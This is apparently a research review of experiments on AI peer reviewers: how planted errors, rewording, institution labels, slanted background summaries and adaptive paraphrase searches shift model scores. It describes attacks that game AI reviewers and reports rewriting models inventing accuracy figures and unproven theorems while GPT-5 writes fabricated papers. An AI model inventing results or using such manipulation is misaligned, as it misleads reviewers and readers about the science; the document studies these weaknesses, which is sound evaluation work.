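Planting five wrong numbers in a paper lowered its scores. The 95% interval for the fall lies above zero for all three models, so they did react to the errors, which neither of the two older experiments showed. But the fall is at most about 3 points in 100, enough to change the outcome only for a paper close to the threshold. For Haiku and Sonnet, it is also smaller than the usual gap between two reviews of the same unedited paper. The fall is visible in the average over 60 papers, but an author with a single review could not tell it from chance.

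The version without experiments or tables was the positive control, and it worked poorly. Opus took off 6.3 points and Sonnet 2.5, while Haiku scored these papers almost the same as the originals. Haiku penalised five wrong numbers more than the removal of every result. The models may have treated the missing parts as file-conversion errors, but a reviewer would still have no grounds to recommend the paper.

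Before running any reviews, Nguyen and Bagci planned a main test of whether five wrong numbers lower a model's scores by the same amount as five missing ones, to within 3 points. They would count a model's result only if the control lowered its scores by at least 10 points. Opus met the 3-point limit, but the control did not lower any model's scores by 10 points, so the test was inconclusive by their own rule, as they report in a footnote.

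This makes the small penalty for wrong numbers harder to interpret. Haiku's score barely depends on whether a paper contains evidence, so its small penalty may have little to do with wrong numbers in particular. Opus's result is more informative because its score did fall when all the evidence was removed, and five wrong numbers lowered it by about half as much.

The right penalty is also unknown, because the study has no human reviews of the edited papers for comparison. The correct values were still in the papers or could be worked out from them, so a human reviewer who found 84% in the text and 81% in the table might ask for a correction and leave the score alone. The conclusions that Dycke and Gurevych broke are more serious faults, since correcting them would mean withdrawing a claim.

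### Quoting a number is not the same as naming an error

Nguyen and Bagci count a review as quoting a wrong number if the number appears anywhere in its summary, list of weaknesses or questions to the authors. They describe this as evidence that the reviewers find the errors, but do not report how often a review objected to the number and how often it merely repeated it. A review whose summary gives the skin disease program's accuracy as 84% would count as quoting the error, although the model had evidently treated the figure as correct.

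The comparison with unedited papers does not resolve this. Between 6% and 14% of reviews of those papers contained one of the planted values by coincidence, which rules out chance as the main explanation for the matches. But a model that copied numbers from the paper it received would show the same pattern, because most of the wrong values do not appear in the originals.

Some other results suggest that many of the quotes were objections. The prompt asked for a summary of only two or three sentences, which leaves room for few of a paper's numbers, yet 57% to 72% of reviews quoted the planted number when a paper had only one. But the experimenters chose numbers that the papers mention more than once, and these are more likely than most to be headline results that a summary would include.

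The scores are better evidence. All three models took off about two points more for five wrong numbers than for five missing ones, which would be unlikely if they had treated the wrong numbers as correct. In an earlier pilot, Nguyen and Bagci showed models the original and the version with five wrong numbers side by side. The models chose the original in 88% to 94% of pairs, and their explanations included checks of the arithmetic. But this task is much easier, because comparing the two versions reveals the differences.

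So the models probably did recognise many of the errors, but nine in ten is an upper limit on how often they named at least one of the five. For any single wrong number, the upper limit is between 57% and 72%.

### Why the written reviews react in some experiments

Planted faults clearly changed the reviews only in the newest of the three experiments, so progress in the models is an obvious explanation. Error-detection benchmarks, which test only whether a review identifies the planted error, give this explanation some support. One such benchmark, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025), is built from 713 pairs, each consisting of a paper and an error that undermines one of the paper's key claims.

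Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and checked that each was detectable. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of them. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which covers eight subject areas, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%. Four cheaper models found between 15% and 31%. The errors differ between the two studies, so the difference in detection rates is only a rough measure of progress.

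A recent model can still do badly at finding planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested three leading models on them with two prompts. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt was 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of errors each model found.

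| Model | Short prompt, astrophysics | Short prompt, machine learning | Detailed prompt, astrophysics | Detailed prompt, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 63.9% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 11.1% | 37.3% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found no larger a share of errors than Alharbi's older models had found in their own test. With the detailed prompt it found three to five times as many, so it was able to find many errors that it missed when asked only for a review. Instructions also helped Alharbi's models, though less. Adding a sentence that told them to check numbers, tables and figures against each other raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The reviewers in the score experiments had ordinary review prompts, which may explain some of their failures.

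Training a model on human reviews seems to do little to help it find planted errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found under 2% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, even in papers on machine learning, the field it was trained to review.

Detection also depends on **the type of fault**. A reviewer can find a number that contradicts a table by comparing the two, but to find a conclusion that goes further than the results, it has to work out what the results support, and the relevant passages may be many pages apart. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that detection of faulty reasoning rose from 36.8% with a single prompt to 68.4% with OpenAIReview, a system that checks one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper. Detection of small changes to formulas improved less, which fits the idea that the models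 lose track of the argument over a long text.

Finding other errors depends more on knowledge than on reading. Dycke and Gurevych cite an earlier study by Zhang and Abernethy, in which GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of errors, and suggest that many of those errors could be found by recall alone. A model can spot a mistake in a standard formula because it has seen the correct version many times. Knowledge also seemed to matter for the citation errors in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 58% of these errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. Some of the machine-learning errors were easier, but the models also seemed to know that literature better.

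**The measure** may also account for some of the disagreement. Dycke and Gurevych count comments about soundness without checking whether they describe the planted fault. Suppose a model always lists five weaknesses, and after the edit it replaces a complaint about a small dataset with an accurate description of the fault. An error-detection benchmark would count this as a success, but the number of soundness comments and the share of positive statements would stay the same. The Oracle does not test for this, because it adds its comment about the fault to an otherwise unchanged review. The experiment therefore shows that the reviews were no more critical on average, but some of them may still have mentioned the fault.

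Benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because a long enough list of complaints will include some of the planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any system, but it made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct, and notes that the more successful systems generally made more comments.

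Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false alarms by running every system on unedited copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of reported problems were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. An area chair sorting through such complaints may well miss a correct one.

There is also good evidence that recent models' comments are worth reading. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The ratings cover only the criticisms that reviewers made, not the faults they overlooked or any scores they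 gave.

### Failing to notice the fault

The simplest explanation for an unchanged score is that the reviewer didn't notice the fault. The clearest case is Alharbi's experiment, in which neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls with depth when the paper's tables show it rising. Giving the models the figures made them worse at detecting faults and raised the scores they gave. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. In those descriptions, the models were producing what a review usually contains, regardless of what the paper said.

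Alharbi's results also show why detecting more errors might not have changed the scores. The two models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected, with an average score of 3.4. If a model gives the weakest submissions a 7, finding one more error is unlikely to lower the score.

AI reviewers have particular trouble detecting missing information. Litvak made some errors by altering text and others by deleting it. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and the assurance that the study reported all its measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but no system's review mentioned this. Litvak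 connects these misses to AbsenceBench, a test in which models compare an original document with a shortened one and list what is missing. Models do this badly even though they are given both documents.

This may help explain why GPT-4o hardly reacted when Li, Li and colleagues removed details of the method. A model can check a false sentence against the rest of the paper, but noticing a missing statistical test requires knowing that the paper should contain one.

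The cause is less clear for broken reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych point out that their experiment cannot distinguish between a model overlooking the relevant passages and a model reading them but failing to detect that the conclusion does not follow. Better handling of long texts might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

### Blaming the wrong quality

A reviewer can also react to a fault but lower the wrong score. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o did this with missing methods, because the presentation score fell significantly and the soundness score did not. They also show a review in which the model treats unexplained details of the method as a writing problem. An area chair who trusted that review would ask the authors to rewrite the section instead of checking whether they ran the right analysis.

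The numerical evidence for this conclusion is weak. The average fall in the presentation score rounds to zero at two decimal places, so it is less than 0.005 points. If all 508 papers received whole-number scores, the total loss is at most two points. A signed-rank test would not normally find such a small loss significant, and the two published results are hard to reconcile without the scores for each paper. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would also produce at least one significant result by chance nearly half the time.

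Some drop in the presentation score would be reasonable, because a paper that no longer explains how the researchers chose their test is harder to follow as well as harder to trust. The more important failure is that the soundness score did not change.

### Noticing the fault without lowering the score

The PaperAnchor reviews suggest that a model can point out an error and leave the score nearly unchanged. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *BadScientist*, where they had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. They told it to use one or all of five tactics: claiming extraordinary gains, choosing flattering comparisons, adding impressively precise statistics, polishing the presentation, or hiding a gap in a proof.

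Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues also ran the models on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to derive two thresholds for turning their average score into a decision. At one threshold, the models accepted about the same share of real papers as the conference had. The other was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance. In the most successful configuration, 82.0% of the fabricated papers were accepted. As *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out, AI reviewers accepted these papers in an experiment, and no conference did.

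Jiang and colleagues found that the reviewers frequently raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. They call this a "concern-acceptance conflict". When explicitly asked to detect fabricated papers, the models did barely better than chance. If they raise concerns about honest papers almost as often as about fabricated ones, those concerns are weak evidence of fabrication, and the models lose little accuracy by ignoring them when scoring.

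*BadScientist* is also not a perturbation test. Its fabricated papers have no honest versions that differ only in the fabrication, so the acceptance rate reflects both how readily reviewers accept false results and how much they favour polished writing and large gains. Some fabrications also leave no trace in the text, such as invented numbers that all agree with each other, so a reviewer who sees only the paper can't detect them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on methodological failures in AI-run research, some natural and some planted. Auditors who had only the manuscript reached 53.7% accuracy, which would be close to chance if the cases were balanced. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when auditors also had material from the research process.

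Wrong numbers that contradict a table are different, because the evidence is in the paper. For these errors, the written comments may be a better guide than the score. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared real papers that had won awards, citations or high review scores with papers that had done poorly. OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5, averaged 22 comments on the weaker papers and 16 on the stronger ones. Choosing the paper with more comments as the weaker of a pair was right 83% of the time. The papers differed in many ways, so this comparison cannot show that any particular fault added a comment.

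If errors don't lower a paper's score, authors also have little reason to correct them. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and Bagci had a Claude agent revise 24 drafts, most of which contained six planted errors. About three errors per draft survived when the numbers weren't checked, and none survived when automatic checks recomputed each number from the data. A fresh AI reviewer gave the drafts with surviving errors an average of 27.0 out of 100, and the corrected ones between 26.9 and 27.5.

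## How rewording and outside cues shift scores

Several studies have measured how much scores change when the research stays the same and only the wording, or something the model learns from outside the paper, changes. In one experiment, a sentence saying that a paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered its score by 0.72 points out of 10. In Nguyen and Bagci's tests, deleting a paper's whole experiments section and every table lowered its score by at most 6.3 points out of 100. The comparison is rough because the models, papers and scales differ, but a reviewer that judged the science would lower the score more for the missing experiments and tables than for the institution.

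### Cautious and confident claims

Wang and colleagues took 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, a quarter of them rejected and the rest accepted at three levels of distinction. They rewrote each paper's key claims in cautious, neutral and bold language. In the invented skin disease paper, a cautious version might say that the program "may help to recognise" diseases, and a bold one that it "reliably recognises" them. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored every version from 0 to 10. The researchers also used the same papers to test the effects of the authors' institution and of background information about the field. The table shows the average score shift in all three tests.

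| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious claims | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral claims | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Bold claims | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| "World-leading lab" | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| "Lesser-known institution" | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Field described as flourishing | +0.16 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Field described as stagnant | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.31 |

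Both models scored cautious wording lower, by 0.39 points on average. Scores for the neutral versions, which served as a control, hardly changed, so rewriting the claims does not by itself lower the score.

Bold wording significantly lowered scores from both models in Wang and colleagues' table. The 95% interval for the drop is 0.02 to 0.18 points for Gemini and 0.10 to 0.38 for GPT. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the bold versions scored nearly the same as the originals, and conclude that the models penalise uncertainty but do not reward confidence. GPT's scores fell about as much for bold claims as for cautious ones, so its results look more like a preference for the original wording than a penalty for caution.

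Gemini's drop is weaker evidence. Ten of the study's 16 comparisons have $p$-values below 0.001. Under Holm's correction, the next result would need a $p$-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and Gemini's is above 0.01. GPT's drop would pass the correction. That drop may also be deserved, because a careful reviewer should object to a claim that goes further than its evidence.

A newer and larger experiment supports the finding about caution. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. One pair of versions differed in confidence, with instructions based on linguists' work on hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") and boosters (such as "clearly"). Six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, then scored each version without seeing the others.

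Confident versions scored higher than hesitant ones across the models, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric. But most of the gap seems to be a penalty for hesitation. All six models scored the hesitant versions below the original papers, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident versions below the originals.

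However, the hesitant rewrites added far more hedges than the confident rewrites added boosters. Hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words in the hesitant versions, while boosters rose from 1.9 to 3.2 per 1,000 words in the confident versions. At those rates, an 8,000-word paper would gain almost 100 hedges or about ten boosters. Adding fewer hedges might have lowered scores much less.

It is also hard to add that many hedges without changing the content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked this with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how factually consistent one text is with another, where 1 is the maximum. The hesitant versions scored 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds of rewrite, and 0.935 after the experimenters removed the hedges and boosters. In an example from their own paper, the original describes a way of altering papers "while preserving" their research content, and the hesitant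 version has "while seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim. A reviewer who takes the hesitant wording literally has a reason to trust the method less, and this may explain part of the penalty for hesitation.

The other pair of versions imitated the English of native and non-native writers. This difference affected the scores much less, and its effect varied from model to model. The result is only partly reassuring for authors who write in a second language, because both versions were grammatical and fit for publication, and differed in things like range of vocabulary and sentence structure. The experiment did not test the actual errors that many authors' drafts contain.

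### The authors' institution

To test the effect of prestige, Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) saying that the paper came from either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution. They didn't change the paper itself. The world-leading label raised scores by 0.25 points on average, while the lesser-known label lowered them by 0.72 points on average and reduced the scores of 88% of papers.

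Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as more than four times the bonus, which is true for Gemini, but GPT's penalty was only twice its bonus, and the ratio of the two averages is just under three. The imbalance also depends on the baseline, which had no label. A model may already score an unlabeled ICLR submission as if it came from a respectable institution, in which case a famous label would add little. Testing a neutral label, such as "a university", would help settle this. The gap between the two labels does not depend on the baseline, and at nearly a full point it is the largest effect in the study.

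The sentence appeared in the system prompt, where authors cannot write. A model also has some reason to treat the prompt's contents as relevant, because the people running the review put them there. The experiment therefore gives a conference good grounds for not mentioning institutions in its instructions, but it does not show how strongly a model would react to a famous name on the title page. At conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers, such as ICLR, an AI reviewer would have to pick up the cue from a leak, an online copy of the paper or a hint in the text.

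The models had the full text of each paper, so they had no good reason to guess its quality from the label, even if leading laboratories do produce better papers on average. That average would justify using the label only for a paper nobody had read. Conferences hide authors' identities so that reviewers will judge the text instead.

### Slanted background on the field

Some AI reviewers search for related papers before they judge a submission. Someone could influence their reviews without changing the paper by planting misleading material in the sources they search. Wang and colleagues simulated this by giving the models summaries of related work that presented the field as either flourishing or stagnant.

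The summaries had smaller and less consistent effects than the labels. Gemini's scores changed only with the flattering summary, which raised them by 0.16, and GPT's changed only with the gloomy one, which lowered them by 0.31. Gemini's rise would not remain significant after Holm's correction, so only GPT's fall is a solid result.

Whether GPT made a mistake depends on which quality it marked down. A reviewer who believes a field has stalled could reasonably think another paper in it contributes less, but that belief is no reason to doubt the paper's methods. Wang and colleagues collected only an overall score, which doesn't show whether GPT marked down the contribution or the methods. In either case, GPT relied on a deliberately slanted summary, and a conference that lets its AI reviewer search the literature would have to guard against that.

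### Rewriting the whole paper

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers in one pass, without human oversight, for about $0.25 per paper. They tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and each reviewer raised the scores of more papers than it lowered. They call this "paper laundering" and define it as cosmetic rewriting that raises AI scores without improving the science.

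The rewriting model's instructions went far beyond cosmetic changes. The model received the AI reviewer's score, summary and lists of strengths, weaknesses and questions. The four prompts instructed it to aim for a score of 10, fix every weakness, answer every question and add any comparisons, related work or method details that the reviewer had found missing. One prompt also included an instruction to use phrasing that would bias an automated reviewer. The model had to keep the paper's figures and tables and stay within 5% of its length, and it could not run any experiments.

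An honest author who worked through the same list would probably improve the paper. Reviews often point out unclear explanations and overly broad claims, and an author can fix both by editing. Some of the 0.45 points could therefore be deserved, because the text is better.

Baumann and colleagues ran two checks on what had changed. In the first, they read the original and rewritten versions of five papers, chosen at random from those whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper had gained an ablation study with invented accuracy figures (an ablation study tests how much each part or setting of a method matters). Another had gained a theorem without a proof, and a third had gained a section of generic answers to imagined questions from reviewers.

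Invented results make a paper worse, so in a directional test its score should fall. Raising the score is a more serious failure than rewarding style. Five papers are too few to show how common such inventions were, particularly since the experimenters picked them from those whose scores rose most.

For the second check, they counted words in all 60 papers. On average, a rewrite added 52 hedging words and removed 29, and it added 34 emphatic words and removed 23. These counts confirm that the style changed, but they cannot show that the content stayed the same.

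The extra hedges are also a puzzle, because these papers became more cautious and their scores went up. Other improvements may have outweighed the hedges, or the hedges may have been of a different kind. Adding "in most of our tests" answers a reviewer's complaint that a claim is too broad, whereas Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges throughout the paper to make it sound unsure.

Part of the gain may also come from models giving higher scores to their own prose. Both rewriting models were GPT models, and GPT reviewers raised their scores more than Claude did. But Claude's scores also rose, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

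The obvious missing control is a rewrite by the same model, without the review and with instructions to change only the language. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) make the same criticism of the prompt and run a test close to this control on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to computational linguistics conferences. Their default instructions follow those of Baumann and colleagues but leave out the parts that could prompt more than cosmetic changes. The scores did not change significantly, even though the rewriting model still saw a review of the paper and had ten rounds of revision instead of one.

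This suggests that the substantive additions produced much of the 0.45-point gain, but doesn't prove it, because the papers and models were different. Hatzel and colleagues used one open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as both editor and reviewer, and it may be a less persuasive editor than GPT-5.4.

Baumann and colleagues consider the objection that laundering improves papers. They agree that language models can make a text more readable, but answer that the changes include no new experiments and suit the preferences of an AI reviewer, and that authors who submit unchecked text risk plagiarism and misconduct. These are good reasons not to launder a paper, but they don't show how much of the score gain was undeserved, because explaining an existing experiment better is a real improvement.

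They also worry that papers will come to resemble each other. They converted each abstract and introduction into a numerical representation and measured how similar each pair of papers was. Average similarity rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. Their significance test treats 6,903 pairs as separate observations, although each paper belongs to many pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny $p$-value suggests. Still, the rise is about one standard deviation, and one would expect a rise when two closely related models write every paper. Because the measure responds to phrasing as well as ideas, the rise shows that the papers sounded more alike, which would make it harder for an unusual style to survive, but it doesn't show that the research had converged.

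### How much of a gain is earned

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) went further towards separating real improvement from flattery. They simulated a conference in which AI reviewers scored papers and a language model revised the low-scoring ones in response to the reviews. The table shows average scores for the human-written papers on a scale of 1 to 10, with acceptance at 6.

| AI reviewer | Before revision | After revision |
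|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.21 | 5.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.77 | 6.04 |

The gains of about 0.3 points are probably somewhat too high. Only papers that scored below 6 with all three models were revised, so regression to the mean would raise their scores even without changes. Each score averages seven ratings from the simulated review process, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. A second review of the unrevised papers would have measured it.

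To find out whether the revisions had fixed anything, Li, Gu and colleagues compared 22 papers before and after revision. They used GPT-5 to find criticisms that appeared in reviews of the original but not of the revised version. Editing could not resolve 56 of these, such as requests for a comparison with another model. Two people checked the other 174 against the text and found that the revisions had addressed 81 of them, or 47%.

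Part of the gain was therefore earned. But the new reviews dropped 230 criticisms, including 56 requests that no edit could have met, and the revision had dealt with only 35% of the 230. The other problems were still there. Some of this is ordinary variation between reviews, since Dycke and Gurevych found that even a trivial edit changes much of what a model writes. So an author can't assume that a revision fixed a problem just because the new review doesn't mention it.

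The check does not measure how many points each repair should add, so 47% is not the share of the score gain that the papers deserved. Repairing one flaw might justify half a point, while repairing ten others might justify no increase.

Another result suggests that style alone could produce a gain of similar size. Li, Gu and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving their content, such as the reported results. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose by 0.25 points, from 5.69 to 5.94, without any attempt to answer a reviewer. This seems to conflict with the null result of Hatzel and colleagues, though differences between the models may explain why. The polished papers may also have been clearer, but nobody checked this.

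Some human-written papers still scored low after the sixth round of rewriting, and these were mostly studies of failures, biases and security risks in AI systems. Li, Gu and colleagues then paired papers of this kind with papers that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the papers about failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. This is weaker evidence than an edit to a single paper would give, because the paired papers can differ in more than their subject. But it fits with the penalty for cautious claims, and it suggests that some authors would have to change their message, not only their wording, to get higher scores from these models.

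### Typos and synonyms

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller changes on GPT-4o and three other models from about the same time. They altered letters or punctuation, replaced words with near-synonyms, or rewrote sentences in a biblical style. Each method raised the scores of most papers. The models gave each paper eight scores from 1 to 10, and the total rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, or 0.3 to 0.6 points per score.

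The experimenters tried dozens of edits on each paper and kept the one that raised the total most, so these figures don't show the effect of a typical typo. When Li, Li and colleagues added typos without such a search, GPT-4o's scores barely changed.

Even so, the misspellings are useful evidence about how presentation affects scores. Misspelling a word cannot make a paper clearer, so the higher score cannot reflect better writing, though part of the increase may be chance variation in scoring.

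Replacing words with supposed synonyms can change a sentence's meaning. One example from Lin and colleagues replaces "implicit relation discovery" with "explicit relation discovery", which reverses the meaning, and another replaces "model" with "paragon". The altered sentences still had an average BERTScore of at least 0.98 for both word-swapping methods, so a high BERTScore does not guarantee that an edit keeps the meaning the same.

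Human readers also had trouble spotting the edits. Lin and colleagues showed master's and doctoral students pairs of papers and asked which one had been tampered with. For the method that produced "explicit", the students were right half the time, no better than guessing. When told that a paper had been altered, they picked the altered paragraph in only 8% of cases.

### When wording should count

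Review forms ask about clarity, so a clearer rewrite can fairly raise a paper's presentation score, but it should normally not change the soundness score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had their reviewers score soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately, which makes it possible to compare these effects. The laundering experiment used only an overall score, so we can't tell whether a reviewer who gave a higher score liked the prose more or found the results more convincing.

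When Lin and colleagues changed the style of a paper's sentences without changing the research, GPT-4o-mini's scores for substance and for comparisons with other work rose. Its scores for clarity and originality were among the least affected. If the model had been rewarding clearer writing, its clarity scores would have risen more than its substance scores.

Clearer writing can legitimately raise a soundness score, though, if the reviewer could not previously tell what the researchers did, so the experimenter has to examine the edit as well as the score. Hatzel and colleagues restrict the edits in advance by giving the editing model a list of permitted cosmetic changes and having a critic model reject anything else. Li, Gu and colleagues have people check afterwards whether the revision fixed the problems raised in the review. Checking afterwards is slower, but it lets the experimenter credit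 a paper for a real improvement, whereas a list of cosmetic changes can only try to prevent one.

A comparison with human reviewers would help to decide how large a score increase from rewording is reasonable. Experts could score the original and the rewrite without knowing which was which. If their scores rose by 0.1 points and a model's by 0.5, the extra 0.4 would need another explanation. Human scores are an imperfect standard, though, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite evidence that language proficiency and writing style influence human reviewers too. People and models may also weigh different things. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 18,000 reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that human-written and AI-written reviews differed in the strengths and weaknesses they mentioned.

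Experimenters need to test confident wording separately, because the right wording depends on the evidence. If the skin disease program has been tested on 40 patients, "may help to recognise" is accurate, and a reviewer who prefers "reliably recognises" is rewarding an exaggeration. After a trial with 40,000 patients, the cautious wording understates the result, and a small penalty for vagueness might be fair. An experimenter could pair both weak and strong evidence with both cautious and bold claims. A good reviewer would prefer the cautious claim only when the evidence is weak. A reviewer that deducts the same amount for caution in both cases is reacting to tone.

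None of these experiments varies wording and evidence together, but Wang and colleagues' results give an indirect indication of how the two interact. The penalty for cautious claims was about as large for the papers ICLR had ranked highest as for those it had rejected. If ICLR's decisions even roughly reflect the strength of the evidence, the two models marked papers down for caution whether or not the evidence called for it.

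## Searching for the wording that scores highest

Most of the experiments so far make one edit to each paper and report the average change in score. An author can instead write several versions of the abstract, have a language model score the paper with each one, and submit the version that scores highest. Testing only one edit per paper can miss most of the score increase available to this author.

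Suppose a reviewer's score depends slightly on incidental choices of wording. Across all the ways of writing a paper's abstract, 70% earn the paper a 5, 15% a 4 and 15% a 6, and the same abstract always gets the same score. If every paper is like this, a single rewording shifts scores by zero on average, and the reviewer passes an invariance test based on that average. But an author who tries ten wordings has an 80% chance of finding one that scores 6, because the chance that none of them does is $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$.

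An adaptive test automates this search. A program proposes versions of the text, the reviewer scores them, and the program uses the scores to decide what to try next. It stops after a set number of reviews and returns the version that scored highest.

### Kaneko's paraphrase search

In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) ran a long search of this kind on abstracts. At each step, a language model writes eight paraphrases, and the reviewer scores the paper eight times with each. The language model then receives the paraphrases with their average scores and writes eight more. The 32 steps use 2,048 reviews in total. The program discards paraphrases that stray too far from the original, using the same limits on similarity and perplexity as Chen and colleagues.

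Kaneko tested the search on 128 unaccepted manuscripts for each of five conferences. On ICLR's scale, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending mainly on which model wrote the paraphrases. Paraphrases written without feedback from the reviewer scored 4.6.

The ordinary paraphrases are a better baseline than the original manuscripts. Kaneko kept only manuscripts that the AI reviewer had scored below half the maximum, so regression to the mean would raise their scores after almost any change. The search scored between 0.6 and 1.8 points higher than the ordinary paraphrases, which scored 4.6. Kaneko attributes this difference to feedback from the reviewer. The baseline generated as many paraphrases as the search did, but unless it also kept the highest-scoring one, part of the difference comes from selecting the best of many scores.

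Three doctoral students compared 64 rewritten abstracts with the originals and rated how well each preserved the original meaning, from 0 to 2. The paraphrases found by search averaged 1.7 to 1.8, about the same as ordinary ones. Kaneko also tried PAIR, a search method that other researchers designed to get around a model's safety training and that does not try to preserve meaning. Its abstracts averaged 0.5 to 0.7. A search for high scores can therefore change what a paper claims if it is not made to preserve meaning.

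Scores rose, but the written reviews did not become more positive. Kaneko found little relationship between how much a paper's score rose and how much more positive the language of its review became. If the new abstracts had raised scores by making the work seem better, the comments should have become more positive too.

### Abstract searches on 100 papers

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a much cheaper search. They used 100 papers, of which 40 had been rejected by ICLR 2025, 40 had been rejected by Agents4Science (a conference that accepts AI-generated papers), and 20 had been published in *Nature Communications*. They changed only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. The reviewers were GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and in the main experiment the model that reviewed a paper also wrote its new abstracts.

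Each search runs for five rounds. In most settings, the model writes four versions per round, 20 in total, and the reviewer scores each version six times. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round only if it scores higher than the current one. A search takes about five minutes and costs about a dollar per paper.

The researchers ran a separate search with each of three strategies. The meaning-preserving strategy allows only paraphrases that make exactly the same claims. The rewriting strategy produces a new abstract from a summary of the paper, so it can change what the abstract includes or stresses. The overclaiming strategy presents the contribution more forcefully.

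With the best of the three strategies for each paper, more than 60% of the 80 conference papers had a higher average score than before, and about 38% had a statistically significant rise. Whether these rates beat chance depends on how the researchers chose the best strategy, which they do not explain. There are two plausible ways:

| How the best strategy was chosen | Any rise by chance | Significant rise by chance |
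|---|---|---|
| By the scores from the search, followed by eight fresh reviews of the winner | Up to 50% | Up to 5% |
| By the final reviews, so that a paper counts if any of its three versions passes | Up to 75% | Up to 15% |
| Observed | Over 60% | About 38% |

The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence. If the researchers chose by the final reviews, a reviewer that ignored the abstract entirely could produce it. Tied averages would bring the chance rate below 75%, by an amount that depends on how often ties occur.

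The significant rises are far more convincing. They occurred in 38% of the papers, or about 30 of 80, whereas chance would produce at most 12 on average even under the more generous method. The reviewers therefore gave many papers higher scores because of their new abstracts.

The average gains of 1.31 points for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT cover only the papers whose scores rose significantly. If the other papers' scores did not change on average, the gain across all 80 would be about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT. The study did not compare these gains with those from a single rewording not selected for its score, so it does not show how much of the gain came from searching.

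Rewriting worked best with both reviewers, by a clear margin for GPT and a smaller one for Gemini. It also gave the model the most freedom, since the model could reorganise the abstract and choose different details from the paper. The researchers had asked the model to make the abstract clearer and more precise, so some of the gain may be deserved.

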